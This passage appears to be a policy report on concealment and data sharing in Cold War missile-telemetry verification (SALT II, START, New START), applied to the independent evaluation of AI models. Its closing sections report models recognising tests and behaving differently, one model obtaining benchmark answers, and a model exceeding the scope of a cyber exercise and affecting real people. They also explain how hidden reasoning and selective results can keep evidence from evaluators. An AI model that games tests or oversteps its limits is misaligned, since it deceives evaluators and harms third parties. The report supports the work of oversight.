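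The SS-18 tests went further. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), they were the first in which Soviet engineers encoded data that would have helped outsiders work out a missile's throw-weight. The tests also hid characteristics of its re-entry vehicles, the heat-resistant bodies that carry warheads down through the atmosphere. From 1981, Soviet engineers reportedly encrypted large parts of the telemetry from three new missiles: the SS-X-24 and SS-X-25, which were intercontinental, and the SS-N-20, which flew from submarines. (The X marks a missile still under development, and the SS-X-25 later became the SS-25.)

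The exact share of missile test data that the Soviets encrypted was classified, and reports of it ranged from 30 to 98 per cent. Senator James McClure put it at 95 to 100 per cent for six missiles, in a list printed in the Congressional Record's *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984).

Such percentages do not show whether the Soviet Union broke the rule. SALT II allowed encryption that did not impede verification, so the charge depended on which channels were encrypted. Engineers could encrypt 98 per cent of a missile's telemetry and still leave unencrypted the few channels that matter for throw-weight, or encrypt 30 per cent and hide those channels. Encryption alone was not a violation, and the United States had also used it. The Federation of American Scientists listed American encryption on some shorter-range missiles and one intercontinental missile, as well as capsules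 that recovered data from re-entry, when extreme heat made radio transmission impossible.

### What the administration found

Reagan's message came with a fact sheet (Reagan Library, 1984) in which the administration found that Soviet encryption had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment after that. It called the encryption on new missiles an example of "deliberate impeding of verification". The administration stated the encryption finding without qualification, though it described violations on several other matters as "probable" or "likely".

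The finding has two parts because the two governments signed SALT II in June 1979 but never ratified it. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty must not "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty while ratification is pending. In the administration's view, this duty lapsed in 1981, when the United States made clear it would not ratify. After that, the United States promised only not to undercut SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and Moscow had said it would abide by the treaty too.

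The legal part of the finding is weaker than the rest. Showing that encryption defeated the purpose of the whole treaty is harder than showing that it broke one clause, and the fact sheet gives no argument that it did. It also lists no encrypted test from the roughly eighteen months when the legal duty applied. The SS-18 tests of 1978 came before the signature, and the encryption that worried outsiders most began in 1981, about when the duty ended.

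The political part covers the missiles that mattered, but there "violation" means a broken promise rather than a breach of law. Soviet officials used this distinction. *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985) describes a secret 1984 American report on the exchanges in the Standing Consultative Commission. When the American side asked why data from an SS-25 test was concealed, the Soviet commissioner denied that it was, and added that the two sides had "no strict obligations" under a treaty that was never ratified. His point about obligations was close to the Americans' own legal analysis, though it fits badly with the Soviet promise to abide by SALT II.

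Schneider (2014), in *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty*, thinks the distinction does not matter, because Moscow has disregarded both political and legal commitments whenever they were inconvenient. That may be a fair description of Soviet behaviour, but the distinction did affect the strength of the American complaint. As the Federation of American Scientists remarked, it is "a tricky business" to accuse another country of violating a treaty that one has refused to ratify.

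The administration had better evidence on what the rule meant. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had accepted a note from Secretary of State Vance saying that the encryption in both 1978 tests impeded verification. According to the executive branch, the Soviet side also said at the Vienna summit in June 1979 that information about "parameters covered by the Treaty", which included throw-weight, must not be encrypted. After that statement, Moscow could hardly argue that telemetry had nothing to do with verification, but it could still argue that the United States could measure throw-weight some other way. Senate staff had noticed this gap when they studied the treaty, and wrote that the two sides had no agreed criteria for deciding when a loss of telemetry could impede verification.

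### The SS-25: new missile or old?

The Soviet Union first tested the SS-X-24, which carried ten warheads, in October 1982 and declared it to be the one new type that SALT II allowed. On 8 February 1983 it tested the SS-X-25, a mobile missile with a single warhead, from the same site at Plesetsk. If the SS-X-25 also counted as a new type, it violated the treaty.

When the United States asked, Soviet officials said that the missile was a modernised SS-13, a largely forgotten weapon from the 1960s of which the Soviet Union had deployed only 60. Both missiles had three stages and burned solid fuel, so the claim depended on whether their dimensions and weights were within 5 per cent of each other. As the arms control scholar Gloria Duffy pointed out in an analysis that Everard quotes, the SS-X-25 did not have to be developed from the SS-13, only to match it in these respects.

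The administration became more certain over time. In March 1983, after an interagency review, Reagan said it was difficult to get "hard and fast evidence" of a violation. In January 1984 the administration called the missile a "probable violation" but described the evidence as somewhat ambiguous. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a presidential directive from that February, dropped the word "probable" and cited "convincing evidence" from two years of tests.

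From the start, the administration also argued that the SS-25 would break another SALT II rule even if Moscow was right that the missile was not new. To stop either side from building single-warhead missiles with room for more warheads, the treaty required the re-entry vehicle on such a missile to make up at least half of the throw-weight. This rule applied to existing types that had a device for aiming the warhead. American estimates put the SS-25's re-entry vehicle at 40 to 50 per cent. The administration based its 1984 claim on the only test for which it had data.

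In June 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, argued that the Americans had underestimated the weight of the SS-13 by leaving out its warhead guidance device and its means of getting past missile defences. He also argued that they had overestimated the weight of the SS-25 because they included a package of test instruments that the deployed missile would not carry.

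The text of the SALT II treaty gives his argument some support. Its definition of throw-weight includes penetration aids. It also includes a device for targeting a single re-entry vehicle, unless the device can add more than 1,000 metres per second to the vehicle's speed. The definition does not mention test instruments. So whether the SS-13's guidance device counted would depend on what it could do, which only the Soviet Union knew.

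Some arithmetic shows how large the American error would have to be. According to the newspaper article *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight at 50 per cent above the SS-13's. Set the American figure for the SS-13 at 100, which makes the SS-25 150, and suppose that its re-entry vehicle makes up 45 per cent of that, or 67.5. Now suppose that test instruments account for 15 of the 150:

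corrected SS-25 throw-weight = 150 − 15 = 135

re-entry vehicle's share = 67.5 ÷ 135 = 50%

smallest SS-13 throw-weight that satisfies the 5% rule = 135 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 129

Removing the instruments would be enough to satisfy the 50 per cent rule. But for the SS-25 to pass as an SS-13, the Americans would also have to have underestimated the older missile's throw-weight by more than a fifth. Everard gives a higher American estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight, around 90 per cent above the SS-13's. On that figure, they would have to have underestimated the SS-13's by almost two fifths. That would be a large error, though not an impossible one for a missile that the United States had observed in the 1960s with the equipment of the time.

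In 1983 Soviet officials had implied that the tests used a light instrument package in place of the real re-entry vehicle. That would help with the 50 per cent rule, because the real vehicle would be heavier, but it would also raise the deployed missile's throw-weight, to 165 in this example, and take it further from the SS-13's. The 1983 explanation therefore conflicts with Akhromeyev's argument, which requires the instruments to make the tested missile heavier than the deployed one.

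Encryption accounted for only part of the missing evidence. The United States had never obtained complete figures for the SS-13's launch-weight and throw-weight, so even with unencrypted telemetry from every SS-25 flight, analysts would have lacked good SS-13 figures for comparison. American collection also failed at times; the ships that watched the impact area were reportedly out of action for at least one test. Moscow could have supplied the weights of both missiles, but SALT II did not require it to, and it did not volunteer them.

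The two American charges are also in some tension. The secret 1984 report stated that the United States had no alternative, normally available sources for the encrypted data on the SS-24, SS-25 and SS-N-20. A few months later the White House had convincing evidence about the SS-25. Both statements can be true, since radar tracks and partial data may build up over many flights. But each success in learning about the missile made it a little harder to argue that encryption had done serious damage.

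### Why Washington would not name the data

Officials told the Federation of American Scientists that the Soviet side had offered to discuss encryption if the United States would say which channels it needed. Washington answered that the Soviets already knew. In Gertz's account of the secret report, the Soviet commissioner instead asked which parameters the United States could not pick up, and Washington refused to say because an answer would have shown the limits of its collectors.

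Of the two requests, the one about what American equipment can do is more dangerous. The one about what the treaty requires is harmless, since both sides could largely work out the answer from the treaty's text and some physics, but an argument over it soon becomes an argument over what the equipment can do.

If the United States had tried to prove its case on the SS-25, it would have started from a public treaty limit, such as the 5 per cent rule for throw-weight, and then named the measurements analysts use to calculate throw-weight, such as acceleration. Soviet engineers understood that calculation, so they would have learned only which of several methods the Americans preferred. The Soviet commissioner could then have replied that American radars and satellites tracked the same flight and could supply the figure without telemetry.

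To answer that, the Americans would have had to say how accurate those other instruments were. If they gave an error of 8 per cent, for example, the Soviet side would learn that it could probably build a missile 6 per cent over the limit without being caught. If they refused, the commissioner could keep denying that encryption had impeded anything, because the rule required the accuser to show harm.

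A list of required channels had drawbacks even without such an argument. The list would have shown Moscow what it could design around, which had worried Graybeal, and which measurements to tamper with. Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence specialist at the Hoover Institution, told Gertz that the United States had built its collection systems without asking what the Soviets would do once they learned something about them, including whether they would use a channel to pass information of their choosing. An AI evaluator who asks for particular records similarly risks showing the developer what the evaluator is looking for.

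The Federation of American Scientists thought that Washington should have named the channels anyway. It argued that if Soviet engineers were already encrypting a channel, American intelligence would lose nothing more by calling it important, and doing so would put pressure on Moscow to stop. This argument is persuasive for the first part of the exchange, where the Americans name what they need, but less so for the later part, where they have to explain why nothing else will do. Yet the secret report assumed the Soviets knew that the United States had no other normal sources. If that was right, Washington had already lost much of the secrecy it was protecting, though an adversary still gains from having its suspicion confirmed.

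Intelligence officials could write a short list of telemetry parameters when asked. *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990), a memo from the National Reconnaissance Office, the American spy satellite agency, records such a request during the talks on START, a later treaty. The answer specified four parameters, whose names censors appear to have removed from the released copy.

### Sound, overstated or unprovable

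Conservatives mostly thought the encryption charge was obviously true. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* called both encryption and the jamming of American satellites interference with national technical means. That description fits jamming, but encryption doesn't affect the listener's equipment, and SALT II expressly allowed some of it. The argument therefore doesn't address whether this encryption impeded verification.

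The Federation of American Scientists was generally hostile to Reagan's charges, but it thought the United States was "probably justified" in claiming that Soviet encryption violated the treaty, given the text and the diplomatic exchanges. It doubted that anyone could prove many of the charges, and it thought this one mattered little for American security. It argued that telemetry was a secondary source and that verifying the most important limits, on the numbers of missiles and warheads, did not depend on it.

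Duffy made a similar point about the SS-25. Its main military advantage was mobility, which helped it survive an attack, and its extra throw-weight contributed little to that. Even if the re-entry vehicle made up less than half the throw-weight, the missile probably lacked room for a second warhead and the equipment to release it. These points don't settle the compliance question, since even a small violation would count, but they make it harder to see why Moscow would have deliberately cheated for so little, unless it mainly wanted a second modern missile and saw the SS-13 as its way to get one.

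Outside assessments of the SS-25 itself were divided. Allowing for measurement error, a Stanford research group found only a small chance that the missile was within the 5 per cent limit, but it also thought Moscow had a reasonable, if legalistic, case. The Arms Control Association considered the American case weak until the administration explained why it left the disputed devices out of the SS-13's weight. Even George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, conceded in a television interview that there were questions about whether "in a purely technical sense" the SS-25 fitted the treaty's language. On balance, the missile probably broke the 5 per cent rule, but this was less certain than the administration claimed in public.

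### The end of SALT II

The Standing Consultative Commission was the one forum that could have narrowed the dispute, but it made little attempt to do so. The administration waited months to raise encryption there, reportedly because it did not want to lend legitimacy to a treaty it disliked, and serious discussion began only in late 1983. On the SS-25, according to Duffy, the Americans accused the Soviets of a violation and told them to end the programme, and the Soviets supplied no information that might have helped.

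Domestic politics in Washington did not encourage patience either. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* quotes a conservative congressional aide named Sullivan, who said before one of the reports that his patrons expected "a larger menu of SALT violations". Moscow had little reason to give up useful secrecy for SALT II, since it could see that the administration was lukewarm about the treaty, which was due to expire in December 1985 anyway.

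In June 1985 Reagan decided to keep observing SALT II, but asked the Pentagon for possible responses to Soviet violations. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) lists his reasons as the SS-25, Soviet missiles and bombers exceeding the agreed total, and the encryption of telemetry. Hoffman's *Reagan Defends SALT Decision* reported that the president promised to "do our utmost" to draw Moscow into talks on a replacement.

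A list of required measurements would have changed the dispute more than a referee would have. If the treaty had listed acceleration as a channel that testers must leave unencrypted, the United States could have pointed to an encrypted acceleration channel without discussing the accuracy of its radars. If the treaty had also recorded the SS-13's weights, the Soviet Union could not have revised them afterwards. A referee could have heard secret evidence in confidence, but it is hard to imagine either government trusting one with it in 1984. Without a list or a referee, the United States judged its own complaint. The main penalty it could impose was to stop observing the treaty, and that also released the Soviet Union from its promise not to hide telemetry.

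## How did START turn a ban on concealment into a duty to hand over data?

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) required each side to broadcast its missile telemetry unencrypted, then hand over a recording and the data needed to interpret it. Under SALT II, the United States had to argue that Soviet encryption impeded verification. START made encryption a breach whether or not it impeded verification, with a few exceptions, and also made it a breach to withhold a recording. George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 31 July 1991, and it was in force from December 1994 to December 2009, with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan replacing the Soviet Union.

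START also changed the general ban on concealment. The treaty text, published by the nuclear-risk nonprofit NTI as *START I Treaty*, forbids "concealment measures that impede verification". It drops SALT's word "deliberate", so an accuser no longer had to show intent. It exempts shelters that protect weapons from the weather, which the two governments had argued about for six years. The exemption was less risky by then because START also let inspectors visit missile bases and count the warheads on their missiles.

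### Measure, broadcast and leave the signal alone

Article X of START, on telemetry, first sets a rule that SALT II lacked. The tester must make measurements on board the missile during every flight test and broadcast all the data it obtains from them, though it decides what to measure. According to the American government's analysis of the article, published by the Federation of American Scientists, this rule stops a state from testing a missile without broadcasting data and then claiming that it has no tape to hand over.

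The article then forbids "any activity that denies full access" to telemetry, giving encryption, jamming, narrow beaming and encapsulation (on-board recording) as examples. Because these are only examples, a new method of denial would also have been a breach. The American analysis describes the banned practices as "intended" to deny access, but the treaty's own wording covers any activity that has that effect, whatever its intent.

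START gave testers more freedom to hide a re-entry vehicle's data than data from the rest of the missile. A tester might have been tempted to hide engine readings by sending them through a re-entry vehicle's transmitter. Article X prevented this by banning re-entry vehicles from broadcasting data about the missile's stages or the device that releases the warheads.

Two days before START was signed, both governments pledged to stop all encryption and jamming during flight tests, starting 120 days after the signing. The pledge was a goodwill gesture with no legal force, and it was to last for a year or until START took effect, whichever came first. START took more than three years to take effect, so the pledge as written expired long before the treaty duty began.

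### The recordings and the key to them

After each flight, the tester had to deliver tapes of everything the missile had broadcast. The deadline was originally 50 days after the test, but the parties later extended it to 65, as the amended text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* shows. The tester had to provide all the information, but it could merge recordings of the same signal from several tracking stations into one, according to another American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*.

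Each tape came with a summary that gave the missile type, the date, the recorder and the contents of each track. The tester also had to list in the summary the times when the recording was missing or poor and, where possible, explain why. If a receiver found a gap that the tester had not listed, it could make a specific complaint.

The tester also had to provide interpretive data, starting with the format of the signal. Digital telemetry is a stream of ones and zeros. Engineers group these bits into words and the words into frames, and each measurement has its own place in the frame. The tester had to state how many bits were in a word, how many words were in a frame, how many frames the missile sent per second and which bits marked the start or end of a frame. It also had to explain any compression or error correction. This let the receiving party separate the channels, though the tester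 could give most of them arbitrary labels that did not reveal what they measured.

For some channels the tester had to supply the real names and the factors for converting readings into physical values. These were the channels needed to work out:

- the acceleration of the missile's stages and of the device that releases the warheads
- the times at which the stages and that device separated
- the times at which the missile received commands to release its re-entry vehicles, and the times at which it released them.

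During the SALT II dispute, Soviet officials had asked which channels Washington needed, and Washington had refused to say. This list answered that question. It revealed less than an American answer would have then, because it applied to both sides and followed from what the treaty limited. It did not show what either side's antennas could pick up.

The tester also had to provide an acceleration profile, a table of the missile's acceleration throughout its powered flight. The table had to give at least five readings a second, with a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared (m/s²) if possible. The tester had to calculate the profile from all relevant measurements, including those made from the ground. If it had made none, it still had to provide a profile based on its engineers' estimates, so it could not avoid this duty by choosing not to measure acceleration.

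The earlier invented example of a missile's last stage shows how much this precision helped. The stage and its payload had a mass of 2,500 kg and accelerated at 80 m/s². An acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² changes the estimated mass by very little:

2,500 kg × 0.1 ÷ 80 ≈ 3 kg

A 5% error from radar tracking changed the throw-weight estimate by 125 kg. Analysts still needed the thrust and the weight of the empty stage. But START also required each side to tell the other its missiles' throw-weight, so analysts had a declared figure to test.

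The receiver also needed a machine that could play the tape, and the two countries used different recorders. Each side had to demonstrate its tapes and playback equipment within 120 days of signing the treaty. If a side later used different equipment, it had to demonstrate that equipment at least 30 days before the first test that used it, and let the other side acquire it. Russia and the United States later agreed to install playback equipment in each other's countries at the provider's expense. The Russian equipment included magnetic tape recorders and their cables, and the American equipment included a Panasonic video recorder and a colour monitor. Further agreements covered spare parts and training. In April 1993, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Agreement Number 11* required the tester to deliver the tapes, summaries, interpretive data and acceleration profile for a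 test together.

The duty to broadcast made the tapes more trustworthy. The receiving country's own antennas usually caught part of the signal, and if the tester had altered the tape, the two recordings would differ. The tape supplied whatever the antennas had missed, such as the start of a flight below their horizon. An AI evaluator who receives a log from a developer usually has no second recording to compare it with.

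### What a tester could still hide

Each side could encrypt or encapsulate some data on up to eleven flight tests a year. A test that used both methods counted as two. If testers had ever flown a missile type with a separate device for releasing warheads, no more than four of the eleven could involve that type. The protocol set further limits:

| | Encapsulation | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Any type | Former and retired types, and up to two tests a year of one existing type |
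| Data | Measurements from a re-entry vehicle | Data about the front section, which contains the re-entry vehicles |
| Part of the flight | Re-entry, while radio signals cannot get through | After the front section or its parts have separated from the rest of the missile |
| Recording | The tester hands it over if it recovers the tape | The tester hands over the encrypted recording, without the details needed to read it |

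The rule on encapsulation exists because the heat of re-entry turns the air around the vehicle into plasma, a gas of charged particles that blocks radio signals. Where possible, the vehicle had to broadcast its measurements from before and after the plasma phase, and to repeat some of the recorded ones afterwards. This let the receiver check that the recovered tape was authentic.

The American Minuteman II missile was exempt. Its designers had built it to record re-entry vehicle data on board for the whole flight, and the United States said redesigning such an old system would be difficult and expensive.

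A state that wanted to encrypt data from an existing missile type had to name the type at least 30 days before the first encrypted test. It then had to keep the exemption on that type until it retired the missile, and could not switch to whichever missile had become most sensitive. No exemption allowed a state to encrypt data about the stages or the device that releases the warheads. States could therefore protect some secrets about how a warhead behaved near its target, but the data most relevant to throw-weight stayed readable.

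### Reporting an incomplete tape

A receiving state that found a tape incomplete or too poor in quality to process had 45 days to send a notice describing the problem. The tester then had 30 days to explain or, if possible, send new copies. Under the 65-day deadline, a tape could arrive as late as day 65 after the test, the notice on day 110 and the reply on day 140.

Sending a notice was much less serious than alleging a violation. The receiver did not have to show that the tester had meant to hide anything or that the missing data mattered for verification. Data could also be missing for innocent reasons, such as damage to a tape during copying or shipping. The procedure was weaker when the tester replied with an explanation and no data. A receiver who did not believe the explanation could take the matter to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which, like the Standing Consultative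 Commission before it, could not impose a ruling.

Most of the Commission's published agreements on telemetry deal with practical matters. A list kept by the US Department of Defense includes agreements on installing playback equipment, delivering tapes, training staff and releasing information. The State Department made a more serious complaint in its 2005 compliance report, which found that Russia had failed to provide all the required telemetry materials for some flight tests. This charge was simpler than the one Reagan had made in 1984, because the United States could compare what it had received with a list of what Russia had to provide, without explaining what its own sensors could do.

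Outsiders could not make the same comparison. An annex to the protocol, the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, barred each government from publishing telemetry another supplied, unless they agreed otherwise. Officials who needed the data for their treaty work could see it, and a government could publish its own telemetry. The secrecy probably made it easier for militaries to accept the exchange, but the public again had to rely on its government's account of any dispute.

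### New START lets the tester choose

START expired on 5 December 2009. The two governments signed its replacement, New START, in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. Under New START, the two sides exchanged telemetry on an equal number of launches each year, up to five each. They agreed on the number at yearly meetings of a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

Each side then chose which of its own launches to share. According to the American government's commentary on the treaty, in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START ABA*, the party conducting a launch had "the ultimate right" to decide. The other side could argue its case in the Commission, but it could not pick a launch or demand a random selection.

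Under New START, a state that intended to consider exchanging data from a launch had to announce the broadcast frequencies beforehand and leave the relevant telemetry unencrypted. The frequencies helped the other side record the signal itself and check it against the tape, as under START. For all other launches, the telemetry annex, published by the US Department of Defense, allowed the tester to use "any method of denying access" to the data. The treaty kept a general ban on concealment that impedes verification, but that ban would have been hard to apply to encryption that the annex expressly allowed.

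The exchange also covered less of each flight. The two sides set rules for later demonstrations in the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012). A second agreement on the same day limited the shared data to the period between ignition of the first stage and the end of the command that separates the warhead-releasing device from the last stage, which ended before the missile released any warheads. The exchange excluded data from re-entry vehicles, and a tester could encrypt that data even on a launch it planned to share.

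New START still required interpretive data on the signal's format, and it required a complete set for every shared launch, whereas START had let testers refer back to data from earlier flights. But New START did not require an acceleration profile, and it dropped START's specific requirement for factors to convert readings into physical values. The receiver could separate the channels but might have to work out what some of the numbers meant, as Brandwein's analysts had done.

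The data also arrived later. In 2015 the Commission extended the deadline for its annual discussion from 65 to 120 days into the year, and each side had 60 days after the annual decision to deliver its material. The Commission decided on the exchange for 2016 launches on 11 April 2017, so data from a launch in January 2016 could arrive about 17 months after the flight.

In the first eight years of exchanges, from 2012 to 2019, every annual decision provided for telemetry on one launch by each side, well below the maximum of five. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* collects these decisions.

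### How much selection matters

Suppose a state carries out 20 missile tests in a year, three of which would reveal something important, such as a much heavier payload than other governments expected. The state shares recordings of five tests.

If a random draw decides which five, all three revealing tests have to fall among the 15 that remain secret for the receiver to miss them. The chance of this is:

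15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 ≈ 40%

If the tester decides, it can simply share five of the 17 unrevealing tests. It can do the same every year, and every recording it hands over will be complete and genuine. Sharing more tests helps a great deal when the draw is random, but hardly at all when the tester chooses:

| Tests shared out of 20 | Chance that a random draw misses all three | Can the tester's choice miss all three? |
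|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | Yes |
| 5 | 40% | Yes |
| 10 | 11% | Yes |
| 12 | 5% | Yes |
| 17 | 0.1% | Yes |
| 18 | 0% | No |

A receiver with some information of its own could do better than a random draw. Suppose that its radars show that eight of the 20 tests involved a new missile, and that the three revealing tests are among those eight. If the receiver may choose any five recordings, it picks five of the eight. It then misses all three revealing tests only if they are exactly the three it leaves out:

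3/8 × 2/7 × 1/6 ≈ 2%

Both methods work only if the tester has to keep usable recordings of all 20 tests until someone makes the selection. Under New START, by contrast, a state could encrypt the data from any launch it had already decided not to share. A developer that chooses which test runs to show an outside evaluator has the same advantage.

Recordings from launches that the tester selects can still be useful. A genuine recording lets the receiver check the accuracy of its own radar estimates for that flight, which helps it interpret other flights of the same missile. But the receiver cannot treat the shared launches as a fair sample of the year's tests.

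### Why the rule became weaker

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia argued during the negotiations that it should no longer have to share telemetry because it was building new missiles and the United States was not. Under START's rules, the country with the newer missiles gave away more. The Obama administration was under pressure to keep those rules, partly because some senators, mostly Republicans, insisted on access to the data. The limited exchange was a compromise. But sharing data on an equal number of launches did not guarantee equally valuable information, because a state could meet its quota with a familiar missile.

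Verification also depended less on telemetry under New START. The treaty defined a new type of missile by its stages, propellant, length and diameter, with a 3% threshold for the dimensions. Throw-weight was no longer a criterion, so the two sides could settle a case like that of the SS-25 largely by measuring missiles at exhibitions and inspections. Inspectors could check the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads by counting the re-entry vehicles on individual missiles. The documents sent to the Senate with the treaty, published by the Federation of American Scientists, accordingly describe the telemetry exchange as "for increased transparency".

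Critics thought the United States had given up too much. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* quoted the State Department's 1991 summary of START, under which the parties had to provide tapes, interpretive data and acceleration profiles "for every test flight". When the two governments agreed to exchange data on just one launch each from 2011, The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, called this a bad precedent. It argued that telemetry helps the United States work out how many re-entry vehicles a missile can carry, and so how many warheads Russia could add if it broke out of the treaty.

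The critics were right that inspections cannot show how many warheads a missile could carry. An inspector who looks under the nose cone sees only the number it carries that day. The shared telemetry would have helped, because it covered the last stage's burn, from which analysts can estimate throw-weight. Sharing telemetry from more launches would not have been enough, however, as long as Russia could leave out its most informative tests. Even without the missing telemetry, the United States could check how many warheads Russia had deployed, which is what the treaty limited.

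### Suspension and expiry

On 3 February 2021, two days before New START was due to expire, the two governments extended it for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). This was the longest extension the treaty allowed.

President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, though Russia said it would stay within the limits on missiles and warheads. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and in June 2023 it stopped providing telemetry on its launches as one of several countermeasures. An exchange based on equal numbers is easy to stop because when one side refuses, the other loses its reason to continue.

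In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to resume inspections or telemetry exchanges. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place, which ended the duty to share telemetry and the treaty's ban on interfering with national technical means. A separate 1988 agreement still provided for advance notice of launches, so the other side would know when to listen, but the tester was free to encrypt whatever the missile broadcast.

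## What can hide the evidence in an AI test?

When missile telemetry was missing, the testing state had usually encrypted it or kept the recording. An AI developer can withhold evidence in similar ways, but evidence can also be missing because the testers ran out of time or the model behaved differently under test. Some of these gaps may be deliberate concealment in SALT II's sense, meant to hinder verification, but many have innocent explanations that outsiders cannot easily rule out.

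### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

Developers often show users only a summary of a model's chain of thought, or none of it, and an evaluator with ordinary access sees no more than a user does. Suppose a model's chain of thought on a chemistry problem includes a remark that the problem looks like a test, and the model then gives a wrong answer. If the summary covers only the chemistry, the evaluator has no hint that the model might have been able to answer correctly.

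One reason to hide a model's raw reasoning is that a competitor could train its own model on the text and cheaply copy some of the original's abilities. Secrecy may also help keep the reasoning candid. A developer that published every chain of thought would be tempted to train its model to write presentable ones, and the model might then learn to leave out whatever its overseers would object to. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) credited the company for not training against the chain of thought.

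Neither reason applies strongly to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol under such an agreement. Refusing to show the reasoning to such an evaluator without giving a reason would therefore be stronger evidence of deliberate concealment than hiding it from the public, which is only weak evidence.

### A different version of the model

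The model in a test may differ from the one customers use. It may be an earlier checkpoint or have different instructions or safeguards. Evaluators usually reach a model through an API, an interface that passes their prompts to the developer's servers and returns the answers, so they have to trust the developer about which version they are testing.

Evaluators who need to finish before a release may have to start while the developer is still changing the model, so the version they test may differ from the one released. OpenAI avoided most of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by giving METR the final checkpoint. The test instruments on the SS-25 raised a similar problem. A developer that supplies a weaker version to get a reassuring result is deliberately concealing evidence. An evaluator who discovers a mismatch still has to work out why it happened.

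### Publishing only the best results

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these comparisons and on 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the Arena let a few companies test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested as many as 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. The Arena also did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

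Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good. As an invented example, suppose that each variant's score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points:

| Variants tested | Average error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | +8 points |
| 10 | +15 points |
| 27 | +20 points |

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by running simulations and entering their own private variants. They had a stake in the matter, since most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than its rivals. Anyone can still check the statistical point without trusting them.

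The Arena allowed this, much as New START allowed each side to choose which launches to share, so it is hard to call it deliberate concealment by the companies. Building several variants and releasing the best is also ordinary product development. The score misleads because readers do not know how many attempts it took. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time.

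The models in that study are long out of date, and some evaluators now see far more of a developer's own results than a leaderboard shows. For an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR (2026) the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. A company can less easily pick flattering benchmarks when it shares that many. But a score still does not show how many times the developer ran the test before reporting a result.

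### Too little time, or safeguards left on

METR did its own small-scale testing of Mythos 5.1, with access to the model for ten business days. Testers need time to find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability, so if they stop early, they are more likely to underestimate the model than to overestimate it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that independent evaluators currently lack both the time and the access for rigorous testing.

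More days would not always help, because evaluators can also run out of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5, the previous version, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not establish a limit. It concluded that finding one by testing alone would require developing more hard tasks.

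Safeguards can hide a model's abilities even in a long test, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, often tests models with some safeguards disabled. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) explains that turning off the filters designed to block unauthorised activity let the institute measure what the model would attempt. AISI also turned off safeguards for tests on its hardest simulated computer network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, but warns that this does not reflect their performance with safeguards on.

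A developer may have good reason to hesitate before giving evaluators a model without safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. AISI had also left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

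A test may be short or restricted because of a release schedule or because the evaluator has few staff, so "deliberate concealment" is usually the wrong term for it. The term would fit a developer that knew its safeguards had caused the model to refuse and still presented the refusals as proof that the model lacked the ability.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a missile, an AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. According to O'Brien, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The model may have left it unmentioned because it had no bearing on the task, not to hide it. Still, anyone who relied on such disclosures in the transcripts would have greatly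 underestimated how well the model could recognise a test.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* that Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research had also found this ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

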